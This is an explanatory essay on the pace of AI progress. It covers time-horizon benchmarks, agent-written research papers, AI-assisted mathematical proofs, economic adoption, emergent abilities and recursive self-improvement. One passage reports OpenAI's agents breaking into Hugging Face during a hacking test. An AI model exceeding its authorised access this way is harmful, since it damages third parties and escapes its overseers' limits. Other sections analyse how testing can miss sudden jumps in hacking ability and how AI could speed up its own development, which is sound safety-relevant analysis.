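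Part of the gap comes from whose time each source counts. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers to a project, and experts may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and replies, correctly, that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are about fourfold and threefold, or seven or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. The adjustment should be smaller if OpenAI's estimates are for an ordinary engineer rather than an expert.

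The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also a projection. The six-hour and nine-hour horizons at 80% success were converted from index scores, not measured by METR for these models. Naam reports an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Mythos Preview is an older model, so the gap for the newest models is probably larger.

Unlike METR's tasks, office requests can also be confused or impossible, which makes an 80% success threshold harder to reach. If one request in ten has no solution, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he reports that its uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

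Human involvement probably makes the agents look worse in OpenAI's data than they would in METR's test. Nobody helps the model during a METR run, but a researcher at OpenAI can step in whenever that is convenient. Sometimes the agent would have finished the task anyway, and the task may then no longer count as one it completed alone.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to assess, but METR's formula allows a rough check. The check assumes that each month's two success rates apply at the middle of their time ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours, on a logarithmic scale). For March, the log-odds of success are −1.21 at 2.8 hours and −1.90 at 5.7 hours, so they fall by 0.69 each time task length doubles. At that rate, the agents would have even odds of success on tasks of about 51 minutes, which is their 50% horizon. The same calculation for October gives 2 hours 13 minutes. The horizon therefore grew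 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

At 80% success, the same calculation gives 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the horizon barely moved. This agrees with Naam's complaint, and the October figure happens to match his estimate. But the result is fragile because it extrapolates a line through two points to tasks much shorter than either. If the same slope is used for both months, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend for METR's data, the 50% and 80% horizons both double about every three and a half months.

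The evidence therefore supports Naam on the level of ability. A model with a time horizon of a working week can't do a week of an OpenAI researcher's job, and anyone who reads METR's chart that way will expect far too much. His evidence that real-world progress is also slow is weaker. The agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and it would take a large change in the mix of tasks to explain that away.

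### From slower developers to faster ones

For a while, the best evidence that AI's test scores didn't translate into useful work was a randomised trial published by METR in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but even after the trial they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

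The trial tested models from early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR reported in February 2026 that more recent models do speed developers up materially. It also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The results therefore left out the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

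The other difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts four agents on four tasks and all of them finish in two hours. A trial that times each task separately records two hours for each, the same as if the developer had completed only one task in that time. METR has been exploring replacements for such trials, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

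The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat their beliefs about its effect as measurements. AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and probably speeds them up now, though by how much is unknown. Faster developers also don't necessarily make a firm more productive, since other steps can hold up the work.

### Two rejected papers

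Research is a harder test than programming, because part of the job is deciding what to try. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that tested agents on such work. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power, to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online.

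The agents did all the engineering and each produced a paper. The original authors reviewed both papers and clearly rejected them, scoring one two out of four for quality and the other one out of four. Kirgis and colleagues then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

The agents' ideas were better than their decisions. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then tested these on poor or artificial data and dropped them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never changed course. They used AI tools to review their drafts, and the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions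 encouraged them to use it all.

Two papers can't establish much about research in general. The reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. They had also spent months on these questions, and many human researchers would write a poor paper on an unfamiliar question in six days. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges most of these limits and notes that its writers are known for doubting explosive AI progress. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their first ideas.

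The harness, the software around the model, may also be part of the problem. It partly determines how well an agent keeps track of a budget and decides when to move on, and it could be improved without changing the model. But METR's researchers also found poor judgement when they asked models to design new evaluations, and OpenAI's researchers still report that their agents struggle with it. Since three groups with quite different leanings found the same weakness, it is unlikely that Kirgis and colleagues saw it only because they expected to.

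### The mathematical results

The best evidence against the claim that AI is overhyped comes from mathematics. Nobody chose its open problems to suit an AI model, and no model can have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist.

Sceptics had good reason in 2025 to distrust claims that AI had solved open mathematical problems. That November, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts that the model had searched the internet and reproduced other people's overlooked solutions. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model had solved another Erdős problem, number 124, and a proof checker confirmed the proof. But the problem existed in two versions, and the model had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his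 papers, which made this version follow from a known result.

The claims made in autumn 2026 are far larger. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by forming a singularity in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

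About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The 10,000 agents' combined working time was about a hundred years.

Outside recognition has been slower. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved on the day of the announcement, though with some controversy. On 21 November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that many people find the result credible but no official body has recognised it. The Clay Institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

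Credit for the proof is also disputed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem with AI tools, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed their approach. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. If the critics are right, the agents would deserve less credit for the central idea, but this would not affect whether the proof is valid.

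A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed much more independent checking. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

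The checks addressed the weakness that problem 124 had exposed. A proof checker can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, two independent tools compared the library's main theorems with the accepted definitions, and several separately written checkers accepted the full proof. A few more checks were still running on 22 November. The library also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but doesn't automatically extend to wider families.

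By December no journal had published a complete account for human readers, and the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate such uses of AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted by the result but said no human fully understands it yet.

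These two successes are among many. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that an OpenAI model proved in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that weaker result in his lifetime.

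These results show that models do more than repeat what they have seen. Their implications for other work are much less clear, because formal proof is the purest case of a verifiable task. Marcus had argued in May that the techniques behind Mythos Preview probably work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies. The Riemann proof is consistent with that view. It also depended partly on human judgement, since Alpöge chose the problem and steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of the mathematics.

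Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the success will spread. He says that after OpenAI upgraded one of its models, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began arriving one after another. He expects something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas in that field have often gone unnoticed for years, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Some AI research is easy to check. Timing a program, for example, can show whether an agent has made it faster, and AI as Normal Technology agrees that progress on such tasks has been rapid.

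But the agents that wrote the two rejected papers misjudged which data to trust and which ideas to abandon, and no quick measurement would have revealed the mistakes. Lean also let the mathematicians accept 17 million lines that nobody had read, which few workplaces can do. A person has to check an agent's legal brief or research plan, and if that takes nearly as long as doing the work, the agent saves little time however often it succeeds.

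## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Even an excellent model changes the economy only when people and firms use it, and how quickly they adopt it is a separate question from how quickly AI improves. The best-known case for a slow spread is by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades.

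"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. It expects controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and it rejects the picture of AI as a new species that decides its own future. The essay is also partly advice, arguing that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, without drastic laws. Adoption figures can test its prediction about how fast AI will spread, but not its advice.

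### Why the later stages are slower

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Models that can do a task, but not reliably |
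| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

METR's time horizons and the mathematical proofs are evidence about invention, which can progress very fast while adoption across the economy hardly changes. One reason is safety. Prospect gives two examples: hospital tools for predicting sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Another reason is that businesses need to reorganise around a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around it.

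Liability matters most in professions such as medicine. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. The figures are old by AI standards, but the laws still apply.

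The guide also corrects the common misreading that the prediction of slow change assumes AI progress will stall. Many of the limits on the speed of change come from law and from how organisations work, so a better model can't remove them by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to treat it as evidence for the thesis, and said a breakthrough the next day wouldn't be evidence against the thesis either.

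This means that nearly everything in the previous two sections doesn't count against the thesis, because those sections concern what models can do. That would be suspicious if no other evidence could count against it, but data on use, output and jobs can. In a footnote, the two concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

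### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half of firms in almost five years. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months, it will take a little under three years.

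Charts that go back before November 2025 can show a jump in AI use that didn't happen, because the survey question changed. Until then the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). More firms can say yes to the broader question without having changed anything.

Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure, with about 41% using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some of them presumably use chatbots at firms that wouldn't report using AI.

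The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that American adults have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in AI adoption, claims in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate AI reached in two. At one elite American college, 80% of students were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). Students already had the devices they needed, could use the software for free, and didn't need an employer to reorganise anything, so they are a good example of how fast AI spreads without the usual barriers.

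Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but someone who asks it one question counts as a weekly user just as much as someone who works with AI all day. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also note that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after it reached 100 million users in two months, with apparently only 200 million a year later.

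Hours of use are a better measure of AI's spread than the number of users. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He translates this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, AI would have to be used in a fifth of all work hours to raise productivity by 5%. These estimates predate much of the growth in coding agents, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

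### From use to results

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI at all. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. They have been much worse at predicting use at scale. In a survey by the bank UBS, 84% of firms expected to have AI "in production at scale" within a year, but only 19% had it by March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026). Firms can try AI with just a subscription, but to run part of a business on it they have to solve the problems in the bottom half of Narayanan's table.

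Effects on profits are also hard to find. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. This is a problem for anyone who expects a sudden boom, though the question is crude, since a firm whose gain grew from trivial to large would count the same in both years. Competition may also lead firms to pass savings on to customers rather than keep them as profit.

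Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because AI is good at coding and developers adopted it early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters at the same date may have been using AI privately, which would have made the comparison misleading.

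The table shows their estimates for developers who use autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

| Stage of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other.

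A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that finished software depends equally on code, X, and human review, H, with both starting at 1:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output rises by at most 26%. Further progress in writing code therefore soon adds little to output unless reviewing gets faster too.

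The number of new apps on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to discover them. They also can't see the software that companies build for internal use, where a lot of the benefit could be.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, treat this study as support for their thesis. They describe software work as deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. AI speeds up the building, but they think better models won't remove the need for people in the other two tasks. The study is less decisive than that, because newer tools have increased releases somewhat further. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and the full set of tools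 raises them by 30%. It is also unclear whether models will eventually review code well enough to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on responsibility, because who answers for a failure depends on law and norms.

### Revenue and young workers

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and Axios reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, and none of the three is audited. Annualised revenue is a projection, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so when sales are growing it is higher than what the company took in over the past year.

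Revenue that more than triples in under a year doesn't fit the idea that AI is a fad, even with a large margin of error. It can still fit the Census figures if existing customers are spending far more. Uber, for example, used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to Hamel and Zanini. But customers may turn out to have paid more than the work was worth to them.

The clearest sign of harm to workers is among the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Their August 2026 update found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement",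 so the researchers aren't claiming that AI has caused mass unemployment.

Other economists dispute the cause. Hamel and Zanini cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his colleagues doubt that firms could have automated so many jobs so quickly, and instead blame higher interest rates and the end of technology companies' pandemic hiring spree.

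The timing is a strong argument against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but a weaker one for the later part, when the tools were much better and the hiring spree was long over. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software developers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. They add that some of the shortfall may be developers who became self-employed, which the method can't detect.

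Layoff data would probably miss this effect. New York asks companies to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI was a cause, and by late May 2026 only one had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to name AI, but they can also shrink by hiring fewer beginners and letting experienced staff leave, which layoff notices don't record.

### Why both sides accept the figures

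All of this is compatible with the view that AI will transform the economy within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that the data can support either side. The fast uptake suggests that barriers are lower than they were for earlier technologies, while the missing effect on the whole economy could mean either that barriers are high or that it is too early to see one. Economists call such a delay a productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganising first, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises.

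In a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving soon, broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI far more general and capable than today's. They disagree about what would follow. Those who believe in rapid diffusion expect such a system to learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, as a very good new employee might. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill alone, however great, doesn't give a system legal permission or make other people's institutions reform.

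Today's adoption figures describe today's AI, so they can't settle how fast future AI will spread. They are strong evidence, though, against forecasts that current models will cause sudden mass unemployment, because that would require thousands of firms to reorganise at once, and firms are still struggling to get past trials.

### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Some of AI's dangers can arise with hardly any adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the evidence for slow economic change but thinks AI's risks are abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, so on misuse they argue instead that defences can keep up.

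A danger can also begin inside a single laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the case to examine whether European law would require companies to report such events. The break-in happened without any customer buying or installing anything. Likewise, AI could speed up AI research even if only a few companies adopted it, and those companies are its most eager users.

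Sceptics reply that ability alone rarely causes a disaster. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and institutions can guard all three. In computer security, automated tools that anyone could download have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build on these defences through resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

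Slow adoption is a good reason not to treat a dangerous AI capability as if it were already a catastrophe, but it also delays defences, which have to spread through the same organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A hospital that needs years to adopt AI for its paperwork may also need years to adopt it for security, while an attacker can start using a model the day it comes out.

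## Whether progress comes in jumps, and whether AI speeds up its own development

Hospitals and governments can prepare for AI that improves gradually. They have much less time if a new model suddenly has a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked, or if AI speeds up AI research so much that companies fit several years of progress into one. People who argue for urgent regulation fear both possibilities.

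### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model is equally likely to get any step right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each step completes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such tasks. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore turns a model that usually fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds, which looks like a jump if testers score only whole tasks.

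The table shows the chance of completing a whole task at different lengths.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The same improvement looks smooth if the tester measures how long a task the model can finish. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99% accuracy, that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model finish tasks about ten times as long. If engineers cut the error rate by the same proportion every year, task length grows exponentially, as it does on METR's chart. But on a task of any fixed length, models still go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in a fairly short period.

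Real agents don't fit this arithmetic neatly, because they fix some of their mistakes and one hard step can matter more than many easy ones. If every step carried the same risk of failure, a model's 50% time horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long. The arithmetic explains how a jump can arise, but it doesn't show that any particular jump arose that way.

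### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described many apparent jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, making OpenAI's GPT-3 larger barely improved its near-zero scores on sums with three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which did clearly better. If arithmetic could appear without warning, a dangerous ability presumably could too.

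In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. An exact-match score gives a model no credit for getting four out of five digits right. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance rose smoothly with model size. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that these models had a little ability, too little for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities came from two all-or-nothing scores.

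Wei and colleagues had accepted in their own paper that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement. But they thought it could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer that could be partly right. Schaeffer's group counted multiple-choice scoring as all-or-nothing too. A model can assign steadily more probability to the right option and still score zero until that option becomes the most probable.

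"Mirage" is too strong a word if it suggests that nothing important changed. Someone who asks an agent to complete a tax return needs the whole return to be correct, and someone breaking into a computer network needs the whole attack to work. For both, the difference between succeeding 12% and 82% of the time is real, even if the accuracy of each step improved smoothly.

They may not notice the jump at the same time, though. An attacker can often try again. At 90% accuracy per step, 20 independent attempts raise the chance of succeeding at least once from 12% to 93%. At 80% accuracy, 20 attempts raise it to only 21%. So for anyone defending the network, the worrying change happens between 80% and 90% accuracy per step, when a tester who gives the model one attempt still sees it fail almost every time. A firm that wants an agent to make payments without supervision may find even an 82% chance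 of success far too low.

Schaeffer's result matters more for warning, because if scores that give partial credit rise smoothly, a company that tracks them can see a jump coming and prepare. But this only works if somebody has already thought of the ability and worked out which steps to measure, and outsiders often see only the final pass rates.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people in spring 2026, largely because of its hacking ability. Marcus argued that the alarm was misplaced, since the model was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index.

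METR's chart doesn't clearly contradict him. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Doubling every four months would have raised that to about 17 hours by April, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least 16". But both estimates were at the limit of what METR's test could measure, so the test could have missed a jump.

Marcus's argument is strong against the claim that general progress suddenly accelerated that spring, but weaker against worries about hacking in particular. An index built from many tests can rise at its usual rate while models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at one important kind of task, so Mythos could fit the overall trend and still be newly dangerous.

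In the autumn, METR saw scores for newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these scores made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-time jump. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

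Smooth progress can also surprise the public when companies hold back their models. If a company gains 15 index points a year but keeps its best models unreleased for eight months, outsiders see no progress and then a ten-point rise, while the company's own researchers see steady gains throughout.

### How AI could speed up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can do parts of all four, but most benchmarks cover only the software engineering. In one early experiment on choosing ideas, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

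In the feedback loop, AI systems improve the software that trains and runs models, this produces a more capable model, and that model finds further improvements. A company can run many copies of the model at once, day and night, as long as it has the computing power.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. Even if AI could do everything human researchers do at the same cost, progress could still slow.

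They therefore ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more researchers or computing power. Their model has three main quantities:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the rate at which researchers improve A.
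- C is the capability of the AI models.

The links between these quantities are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Writing ε(Ȧ,A) for the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The term ε(Ȧ,A) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, apart from any help from AI. Economists have estimated similar elasticities for industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found them well below 1, which is why steady progress in those industries has required more and more research. The product ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) is the contribution of the AI loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find improvements faster.

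A hypothetical example shows why the total has to exceed 1. Suppose ε(Ȧ,A) is 0.3 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1%, the total is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each doubling of A then multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. That rate would have to double to keep A growing by the same percentage each year, so A's percentage growth slows by 13% with each doubling. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.6% instead, the total is 1.1, and percentage growth becomes 7% faster with each doubling.

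Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain at AI companies since coding agents appeared has been 9% per point. The best models gain about 15 points a year, so 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold yearly increase in productivity, and 15% to about an eightfold one. On this estimate, the feedback loop was not yet strong enough in September 2026, but they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

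The 9% estimate is based on engineers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge this. If the engineers overestimate their speedup, the feedback loop is weaker than the estimate implies. The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on a simplified model and on how well Epoch's index measures capability.

Elasticities can also change, so a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If models write code well but have poor judgement about which experiments to run, human judgement becomes the bottleneck. Experiments need computing power however quickly an agent can set them up, and a shortage of good training data could hold models back. A company may be able to overcome some of these limits, because better models earn money that pays for more computing power. But the supplies of electricity and capital are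 limited.

The loop may also work only for narrow abilities. AI could become very good at making training programs more efficient, which is easy to measure, without improving much at work whose results are hard to check, such as research judgement. This fits the evidence from tests and from the rejected papers. AI companies could see rapid progress in their own laboratories while most of the economy changed little.

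### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

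Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of the computing power used in training, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 employees. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met with METR frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

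The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic's safety documentation for one of its Haiku models gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and thezvi attributes the rise to 1.9 to the newer internal models, which people outside the company could not include.

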